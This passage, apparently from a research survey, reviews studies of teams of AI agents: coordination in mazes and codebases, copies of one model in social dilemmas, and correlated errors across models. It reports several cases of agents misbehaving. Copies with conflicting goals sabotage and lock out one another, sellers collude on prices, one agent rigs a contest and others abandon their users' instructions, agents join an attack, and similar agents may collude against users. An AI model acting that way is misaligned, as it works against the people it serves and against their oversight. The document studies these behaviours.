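The maze tests whether agents can understand each other, but it gives them little reason to divide the work. Both must agree on every move, so they gain nothing by acting in parallel, and neither has to work out which role to take. The maze also involves only two agents, so it doesn't test the additional problems that larger teams face.

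The maze also gives neither agent a reason to withhold information, since both need the same route. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents help when they gain nothing from it. Ten copies of a model had tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. There was no penalty for sending a piece, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Teams of o3 completed 17 per cent of the tasks that perfect cooperation would allow, and teams of the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. o3 reached 95 per cent when a program answered every request automatically, but 15 per cent when a program made the requests and the agents only had to answer them. So o3 could ask for information and use it, but often failed to pass it on, even to its own copies. Every team consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment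 doesn't show whether different models would have helped each other more or less.

### Newer models

An earlier version of *The Collaboration Gap* appeared in November 2025, and even the newest models it covers, such as GPT-5, are now more than a year old. GPT-5 had already almost closed the gap on these small mazes. On grids of eight or ten cells a side, its performance fell only a little, while that of the other strong models fell considerably. Newer models might therefore do the task easily.

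Smaller models still struggle with this task. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same kind of maze, including GPT-5.4 nano, which solves more than 85 per cent of the mazes alone when it sees the full map. When each agent received everything its partner wrote, success stayed close to zero through four rounds of messages. The researchers count a maze as solved only if every move is right, which is a stricter measure than the weighted score.

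Shi and colleagues got better results by having agents send only a probability for each of the four directions. A small program, trained on 100 other mazes, then corrected these probabilities for each model's typical errors. After four rounds, the correction had at least doubled the success rate. Much of the gain for GPT-5.4 nano came from the goal always being at the bottom right, which makes down or right the correct move 97 per cent of the time. A crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the trained program.

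Models also have difficulty conversing in tasks other than mazes. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) used games in which each player holds private information, and gave the players a fixed amount of text to spread over one or more turns. The models often did no better by conversing than when one wrote a single summary and the other acted on it. People did about as well as the models while using less text.

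A newer test that includes mixed pairs uses the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which one player sees a bomb covered in puzzles and the other has the manual for defusing it. In *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models tried to defuse ten bombs in real time. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two open models. None of these pairs defused any bombs, while pairs of people averaged 2.8. When the clock was paused while the models wrote, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each defused one. Pairs of different models spent a larger part of the game on messages. Perhaps different models need more words to understand each other, which would fit with the more frequent disagreements in the mazes.

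The mixed teams in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, mentioned earlier, had three members each, and some included recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four of these teams scored 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower on coordination than the average of the same models playing with copies of themselves, but 0.5 to 2.0 points higher on basic tasks. Adding a strong model did not make its team-mates coordinate better. As in the mazes, results also depended on which model took which role.

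## Teams of dozens of copies at work

Pairs and trios of agents, like those in the mazes, have few chances to get in one another's way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers much larger teams, with up to 80 agents working on the same software. Every agent in a given team ran the same model from Anthropic's Claude family, so the experiments show how copies behave together but not whether a team of different models would have done better or worse.

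### Searching for software flaws

The usual way to find security flaws with AI is to point separate agents at separate pieces of code. Anthropic compared this with a coordinated team of 45 agents, all given the same prompt to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new.

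The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Independent agents running the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000. But the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project, while the team could search anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws outside the core. If we count only the team's flaws in core code but all of its tokens, it used about 200,000 per flaw. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable on core code, and 21 flaws are too few to conclude much from the remaining difference.

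Nobody tested independent agents with the same freedom. Without a forum, copies choosing for themselves might well have searched the same places.

The two searches had only 12 flaws in common. This is a small share of 266, but it is more than half of the 21 that the independent agents found, and the overlap could not have exceeded 21. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws the core code contains, by the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. The team caught 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, so it probably caught about 57 per cent of all the flaws there. It found about 133 in the core, which suggests a total of around 230. The true number is probably higher, because both searches would tend to find the easy flaws first.

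The two searches were not redundant, even though they used the same model. The team searched where it thought flaws would be easiest to find, while the independent agents searched where they were sent. Some of the team's agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But the choice of model mattered a great deal, since a coordinated team running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

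### Building a game with up to 80 agents

When agents search for flaws, one that misses something does not harm the others' work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* reports that teams tend to gain on tasks that split into parts, but can do worse than a single agent when the parts depend closely on one another. Anthropic tested this harder case by giving teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser.

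Agents submitted their work as pull requests, proposed changes that someone has to merge into the main version of the program. Larger teams merged a smaller share of them, and the drop was steep for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 team opened 980, but both merged few of them. Their agents often changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the changes. Teams of the three newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, merged most of theirs.

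The researchers also measured how much code the agents shared. If $p_f$ is the proportion of file $f$ that an agent wrote, its score is

$$\text{code sharing} = \frac{\sum_f p_f\,(1-p_f)}{\sum_f p_f}$$

An agent scores 0.15 if it wrote all of one file and a quarter of another, and 0.75 if it wrote a quarter of each of two files. By this measure, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict by hardly working together, since the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of sharing.

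Working in separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicting edits, and human programmers do it too. It is hard to tell whether it hurt the teams' work here, because all the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and baffling interfaces. The merge rate shows how smoothly changes went through, but it is weak evidence of whether the pieces worked well together.

Assigning the agents roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had more success by changing how agents picked their tasks. He had 16 copies of Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the system that stored the code made the slower one choose another. Because order of arrival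 settles who gets a task, the copies don't need to differ in any other way.

The method worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle a random selection of the kernel's files, so that each agent had a different set of files left to work on. The agents then hit different bugs and could work in parallel again. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in fees, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux.

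### When every copy makes the same choice

Copies also made the same choice when nothing required it. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a team to have each member create something impressive, over half chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

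Only three things distinguish one agent from another: the model, the software around it, and the context, meaning the text it has received so far. If all three are the same, an agent that makes a poor decision is likely to have plenty of company. Suppose each of $N$ agents makes a certain bad decision with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is $\rho$. The average number of bad decisions is $Np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance is

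$$Np(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

If each of 30 agents has a probability $p = 0.1$ of making a bad decision, there are three bad decisions on average. If the agents decide independently, the standard deviation is 1.6, and more than seven bad decisions are very unlikely. If their decisions are perfectly correlated ($\rho = 1$), there is a 90% chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 10% chance that all 30 do. A system that can tolerate seven bad decisions at once will therefore almost always work with independent agents, but will fail one time in ten with perfectly correlated copies.

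Such a collapse happened in a job queue test where agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often is a reasonable tactic for one agent if the rest hold back, but it fails when every copy does it. Being copies may not fully explain the flood, because different agents would also have a reason to ask more often than their rivals. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though whether they followed the rules would depend on their prompts and their model.

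Copies also coordinated when they were supposed to compete. Groups of three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Sellers running quite different models could also do this, since the board shows everyone's prices.

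Most of these are single episodes, but *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) measured uniformity in 540 agents that had to decide how much of a resource to take. It classed 92 per cent of the Claude agents, 95 per cent of the Amazon Nova agents and all of the Meta Llama agents as the same cooperative type. People vary much more, and some are free riders. For 141 of the agents, taking a lot was the only way to stay solvent and would not have harmed anyone else, yet none took the maximum, and between 22 and 32 per cent of agents in this position became insolvent. The agents were not given different personas or preferences, which might have made their choices more varied. Mixing the three companies' models would not have added much variety here, because they behaved alike.

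Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes. Different histories may not be enough to make agents' errors independent when the question is hard. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies of a Claude model were all wrong about a team-mate at least 4.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

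### Facts that only one member knows

A team can also fail because its members don't use what each of them knows. Anthropic had groups of four copies choose between two options, such as two job candidates, by discussing them and then voting. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong option. Each agent also held facts that the others lacked, which together pointed to the right one.

Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Even after discussion, these weaker groups did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They relied on what every member already knew, and the decisive facts either went unmentioned or were outweighed by the apparent consensus.

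Groups of people fail in the same way, so the fact that the copies are identical may not be the cause. It doesn't prevent the failures either, because an agent can't see a fact that appears only in another agent's prompt, even if both run the same weights. The copies of o3 described earlier, for example, often failed to pass on information that their team-mates needed.

Telling agents to trust one another more would also make them easier to mislead. An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter will do better in the group vote but worse when the dissenter is lying. In a related test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

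### Copies with incompatible instructions

Copies can come into open conflict when their prompts give them incompatible goals. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times per model, four hours each time.

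With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were hindering them on purpose. They obstructed one another's work and protected their own, using more aggressive methods as the conflict went on. The researchers counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end it. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some settlement within two hours.

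A truce did not always mean that the agents had behaved well. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid the damage before the three agreed to a truce. In many of the better runs, the agents apologised to one another in notes, cleaned up what they had done and asked a person to decide. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions, which presumably was not what their users wanted.

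Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour to agents not considering what the others were trying to do. A copy is unusually well placed to work this out, because it could ask what would make it behave as the other agent was behaving. An obvious answer is that the other agent had different instructions. The older models mostly didn't reach that conclusion, even though they had the same weights as their opponents.

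*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem, in which agents had to satisfy separate requirements in one program. On tasks with contradictory requirements, a single agent that saw both passed 98 per cent of the time, so one program could satisfy both. Agents that each saw one requirement and worked in parallel passed 38 per cent of the time, even though they could check their work against the correct tests. Running the agents one after another recovered much of the loss, but this is impractical with hundreds of agents.

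### Teams that mix models

Large groups of agents are not always copies of one model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one attack. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the agents' activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

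*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* gives the most direct comparison between teams of copies and teams of different models. Its mixed teams of three coordinated worse than the copies but mostly did better on basic tasks. The agents act as a warrior, a forager and a miner who explore a generated world, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks need two or three agents to act at the same moment, and others need one agent to finish what another has started. Copies relied heavily on messages. Without them, the coordination score of three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent of the maximum.

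On average, the six mixed teams lost 3.3 percentage points on coordination and gained 1.1 on basic tasks, which left their total 0.8 points lower. The coordination loss was largest, at 6.9 points, when Gemini played the warrior alongside two Gemma models. Reassigning roles among the same three models cut the loss to 3.3 points.

Part of this loss could arise without a clash of conventions. Suppose a joint task succeeds only if both agents do their part, which one model does 90 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. Two copies of the better model succeed 81 per cent of the time and two copies of the weaker one 9 per cent, an average of 45. A mixed pair succeeds 27 per cent of the time. In general, the average for copies exceeds the mixed pair's rate by $(a-b)^2/2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two models' success rates, so a mixed pair of unequal ability scores below that average even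 if the models understand each other perfectly.

That cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B had fairly even scores when each played with its own copies (4.2, 8.8 and 7.2), but together they scored about 3.7, lower than any of the three. Each mixed team played ten games, so the difference from GPT-5.4's 4.2 could easily be chance. The researchers call their mixed-team results initial evidence and suggest that different models may have to align their conventions and how far ahead they plan.

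Different models bring different habits to a shared job. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), models rebuilt 200 existing programs. Agents running GPT-5.6 models worked mainly in Python in 86 to 92 per cent of tasks, whatever the original language, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 tried to keep the original language in 69 to 82 per cent. A GPT and a Claude starting separate halves of one program would often need to discuss which language to use, while two copies of GPT-5.6 rarely would.

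Mixing models can greatly help or hurt a team whose members do different jobs. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) studied teams in which one model plans and another carries out the plan, and compared them with teams of copies after adjusting for cost. For example, if a team of copies scores 40 for $1 and a team of another model's copies scores 60 for $3, a mixed team that costs $2 has to beat 50. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 beat this baseline by 44 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 fell 36 points short. With its roles swapped, the successful pair scored 8.1 points below the baseline.

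Mixed teams also did well in *AgentFugue* (2026), where agents work on long research tasks and read one another's findings through a shared hub. Adding a different model improved results faster than adding another copy, partly because the new model searched in new directions. Each agent works on the whole problem and can use a good answer from any other, so the team loses little if its members work differently.

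## Whether models cooperate more with their own kind

In most of the experiments so far, the agents shared a goal. But copies of a model may work for different users, and one copy can then gain at another's expense. Researchers study such conflicts with social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if everyone cooperated.

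### Two social dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to test language models, with your points first and your partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

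You earn one point more by defecting, whatever your partner does. But if you both defect, you earn 1 point each instead of the 2 you would each earn if you both cooperated.

The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. In the three-player version, each player has one point and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally, so each point contributed gives every player half a point. The table shows your payoff.

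| | Neither partner contributes | One partner contributes | Both partners contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| You contribute | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| You keep your point | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A player always earns half a point more by keeping the point, but each of the three gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if all keep theirs.

Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. In one-shot dilemmas, the recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, and it kept its point instead of contributing it in about 80 per cent of public goods games. Earlier studies had linked selfishness to training in step-by-step reasoning, but in this study models that answered without reasoning also defected.

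### Why a copy might cooperate with a copy

Suppose you play the prisoner's dilemma against someone who always decides exactly as you do. You will either both cooperate and get 2 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each, so it seems better to cooperate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

The argument doesn't need a perfect copy. Suppose that with probability $s$ your partner reasons as you do and makes the same choice, and that otherwise it cooperates with some probability $q$ whatever you do. Cooperating then earns $2s + 2q(1-s)$ on average and defecting earns $1 + 2q(1-s)$. The difference is

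$$2s - 1$$

so cooperating is better when $s$ is above 50 per cent, whatever $q$ is. If a partner who doesn't match you always does the opposite, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

The standard argument for defecting is that your choice may be good evidence of what a similar partner will do, but it can't change what they do. If your partner cooperates, you get 3 by defecting instead of 2, and if it defects, you get 1 instead of 0. Philosophers call this view causal decision theory. The rival view, evidential decision theory, says you should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome.

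The dispute is unresolved. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI makes it less of a philosophical curiosity, since two agents may use the same model to decide. But being identical doesn't by itself lead to cooperation. When told that its partner was 100 per cent similar, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defecting was better whatever its partner did, that its partner would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. Copies that reason this way end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

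If copies cooperate more with each other than with other models, there are three possible causes. One is similar dispositions, since two agents that both tend to return favours will cooperate whoever they think they are playing. Another is belief in similarity, which gives an agent a selfish reason to cooperate if it accepts the superrational argument. The last is favouritism, in which a model gives up points for its own kind that it would not give up for others. To separate these causes, researchers have to vary who the partner is independently of what they tell the model about it.

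### Telling a model how similar its partner is

Kundu and colleagues varied only what they told the model. They gave it a percentage, from 0 to 100, for how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, and explained that similarity meant reasoning alike about the same strategic problem. They added that the partner saw the same information and that both players were independently maximising their own points. The percentages were invented, so the effect comes from belief in similarity rather than similarity itself.

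Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent stated similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, with a slight rise in cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the stated similarity was 80 per cent, then fell back to zero. At 100 per cent similarity, it reasoned much as GPT-5.4 mini had. The researchers ran each model only ten times per level, so the rates are approximate.

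The models' responses often matched the arithmetic above. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5, with the other payoffs adjusted to match, the threshold fell from 50 to 20 per cent similarity, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower similarity. With more reasoning effort, Gemini also switched to cooperating more sharply, at about 50 per cent similarity.

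In the three-player public goods game, cooperation was much rarer. Gemini still contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60 per cent, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each partner is 50 per cent similar, there is only a 25 per cent chance that both will contribute, but that shouldn't matter to a player who maximises its expected points. Contributing returns 0.5 points, plus another 0.5 for each partner who also contributes, for an average of $0.5 + s$. It is therefore worthwhile once $s$ exceeds 50 per cent, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma. The models were either more cautious than they needed to be to maximise expected points, or worse at calculating them for a group.

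Other results suggest the models responded partly to the wording. When the researchers described the same percentages in terms of how *different* the partner was, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen often cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also cooperated when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how a partner will play.

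### Models that overrate their similarity

To see whether real similarity scores could be high enough to support cooperation, Kundu and colleagues gave five models the same sets of questions, including moral dilemmas, a personality test and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They measured similarity in two ways. The first was a fixed formula, usually how often two models gave the same answer. For the second, they showed one model another's answers and reasoning and asked it how similar the two of them were.

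The scores mostly ranged from 62 to 99 per cent with both methods. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where the models often gave different answers but still rated themselves highly similar after reading each other's reasoning. The judging model did not see its own answers, so it could only compare the other model's reasoning with what it expected its own to be. The ratings depended more on the judging model than on the model being judged. Judges gave lower ratings when they saw only the answers, without the reasoning.

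The models' own similarity ratings affected how they played. Two players earn 1 point each if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. With similarity scores based on agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, the models averaged 1.02 points, so they almost always defected. With their own ratings from the same exam, they averaged 1.62. Different models can therefore cooperate because they mistakenly think they are alike, so a model's willingness to cooperate with a supposed copy is weak evidence that the two reason alike.

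### Telling a model that it is playing itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, ran a repeated public goods game and told models they were playing either "another AI agent" or a model with their own name. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each point contributed lowered the giver's score by 0.2 points and raised the partner's by 0.8.

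The researchers also gave each model one of three prompts: a collective prompt to prioritise collective welfare, a selfish prompt to maximise its own payoff, or a neutral prompt that only explained the rules. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. No model actually played itself, so any difference between the two conditions comes from what the models were told.

In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons, and stopped repeating the rules and the partner's name every round. The table shows how many more or fewer points (out of 10) each model contributed per round when told it was playing itself. It covers only games where both players had the same prompt.

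| Model | Collective, first | Collective, second | Neutral, first | Neutral, second | Selfish, first | Selfish, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

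In the first experiment, models with the collective prompt contributed less when told they were playing themselves, and models with the selfish prompt contributed more. Being told this seems to have weakened the effect of both prompts. Neither superrationality nor favouritism would explain why a model told to care about the group contributes less when playing a copy of itself. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were wary of an opponent with abilities like their own, but found few explicit comments about this in the models' reasoning.

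The effect was fragile. Across the nine combinations of prompts and four models, 14 of the 36 differences changed sign in the second experiment, and most shrank. The repeated reminders in the first experiment may have made the models suspicious. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about "the SEVENTH reminder" and described the tone as increasingly competitive.

In a third experiment, four instances of the same model played together. When told that it was playing itself, Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective prompt contributed up to 2.5 points more, the opposite of the first result. Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more with the same prompt but less with the selfish prompt. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Because the players were copies whether or not they were told, this experiment also tests the effect of the label rather than of having the same weights.

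The label is also a rough way to make a model think it is facing itself. The prompt gave the partner's name, as in "You will play a game with GPT-4o", and the model had to recognise the name as its own. Long and Teplica didn't test prompts that named a different model, so some of the effect could come from seeing any specific name.

### Pairing copies and pairing different developers

Neither of these studies compares play between copies with play between different models when the models aren't told who they are facing. Affonso (2026) comes closer in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tests 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. Sixteen of the models, mostly smaller ones, played every other model and themselves. The prompt described the partner only as another player, so a model could respond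 to its partner's moves but not to its partner's identity. The design therefore tests the effect of similar dispositions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative models cooperated less when paired with models that tended to defect. Many models respond strongly to the partner's last move. In the cooperation games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 0.3 per cent after its partner defected. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in either case, at about 2 per cent after cooperation and 1 per cent after defection.

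Differences like these can make copies appear to favor each other. For example, one model might cooperate first and then copy its partner's last move, while another always defects. In a ten-round game, two copies of the first model would cooperate every time and two copies of the second never would, an average of 50 per cent. If the two models played each other, the first would cooperate once and the second never, an average of 5 per cent. Pairing copies therefore raises cooperation tenfold, although neither model's strategy depends on who its partner is. Only the cooperative model benefits from being paired with a copy of itself, so GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperates, would gain nothing.

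Models from the same developer do not always cooperate at similar rates. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's four larger models were all between 69 and 71.5 per cent, but OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent, and its small models became less cooperative with each generation. Google's rose from 8 to 57 per cent over a similar series. The lowest and highest rates aren't strictly comparable, because nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only against simple programs with fixed strategies.

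The models differed much less in games where they had to coordinate, with success rates between 62 and 85 per cent. Affonso concludes that the pairing of developers' models matters more when agents have to trust each other than when they are simply competing.

### Is there any sign of favouritism?

The evidence for favouritism is weak. Kundu and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason for every model, while concern for the players' combined payoff was rare. Superrational reasoning became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of answers. They also cite a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects its partner to reason the same way, not on whether they are the same model. Stated reasons are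 an imperfect guide to what drives a model's choices, but these results suggest that models cooperate more from strategic reasoning than from favouritism.

A better test would use a game in which the partner has no choice, such as the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the split. A superrational player has no reason to be generous in this game, because the partner makes no decision that could mirror its own. If a model gave more to a recipient described as its copy than to one described as another model, that would be much better evidence of favouritism. Affonso's study includes the dictator game, but without telling the models who the recipient was.

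### Rules that make cooperation pay

Agents can also cooperate without being alike if the rules make it worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of rule across four social dilemmas. With repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before. With mediation, players can let a third party decide for them, following a published plan that depends on which other players have also delegated. With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. In the table, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

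| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, all four kinds of rule can make cooperation a stable choice for selfish players. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediation do better in practice because they are easier to understand, while reputations must be interpreted. The rules also worked better when the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned most became more common. Repetition, mediation and contracts then scored 0.99 or more, and the score without any rule fell to 0.02.

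Repetition encourages cooperation most when the players don't know which round is the last. In Affonso's games, the players knew there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten.

Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores alongside these rules. Scores based on moral and personality questions recovered about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than mediation. But that figure comes only from the prisoner's dilemma, where models generally did best, while the figures in the table are averages over four games. Kundu and colleagues also warn that someone could invent a similarity score to manipulate an agent, and that agents that really are similar could use one to collude against their users.

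## How often different models make the same mistake

Kundu and colleagues usually measured the similarity of two models by how often the models gave the same answer. This doesn't tell us much about whether one model would catch another's mistakes, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. We have to look at the questions they get wrong to see whether they share mistakes.

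Suppose two pairs of models each answer 100 four-option questions. Each model in the strong pair gets 90 right, and each model in the weak pair gets 60 right.

| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84 | 40 |
| Only one right | 12 | 40 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 15 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 55% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 25% | 75% |

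The strong pair agrees more often overall, but when both models in a pair are wrong, the weak pair is three times as likely to give the same answer. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, so the strong pair's one match could easily be a coincidence. The two weak models are wrong in 15 of the 55 cases where they agree, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

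### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using the models' published answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set is from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and has 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other is from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which includes commercial models, and has 14,042 questions with four options.

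| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on wrong answers more often than they would by chance, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM. Some pairs from different companies made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22 per cent of the HELM questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those. The researchers who compared them know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

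They then estimated how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement on errors when the other features stay the same. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, give the same wrong answer on about 0.40 of the questions they both get wrong, which is 0.27 above chance. Sharing a company adds 0.066 and sharing an architecture adds 0.076, so sharing both increases the agreement above chance by about half. On HELM, sharing a company adds only 0.022.

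More accurate models also agree more on their errors, even when they come from different developers and have different architectures. On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation above average accuracy give the same wrong answer to an estimated 74 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 52 per cent for two models that are each one standard deviation below average. On Hugging Face, the figures are 45 and 39 per cent. This makes it harder to find a good second opinion, because the models most likely to be right are also the most likely to give the same wrong answer when they both err.

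Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been a poor fit. If all the firms had used the same model and job description, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and 75 per cent would have got none.

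### Correcting for accuracy

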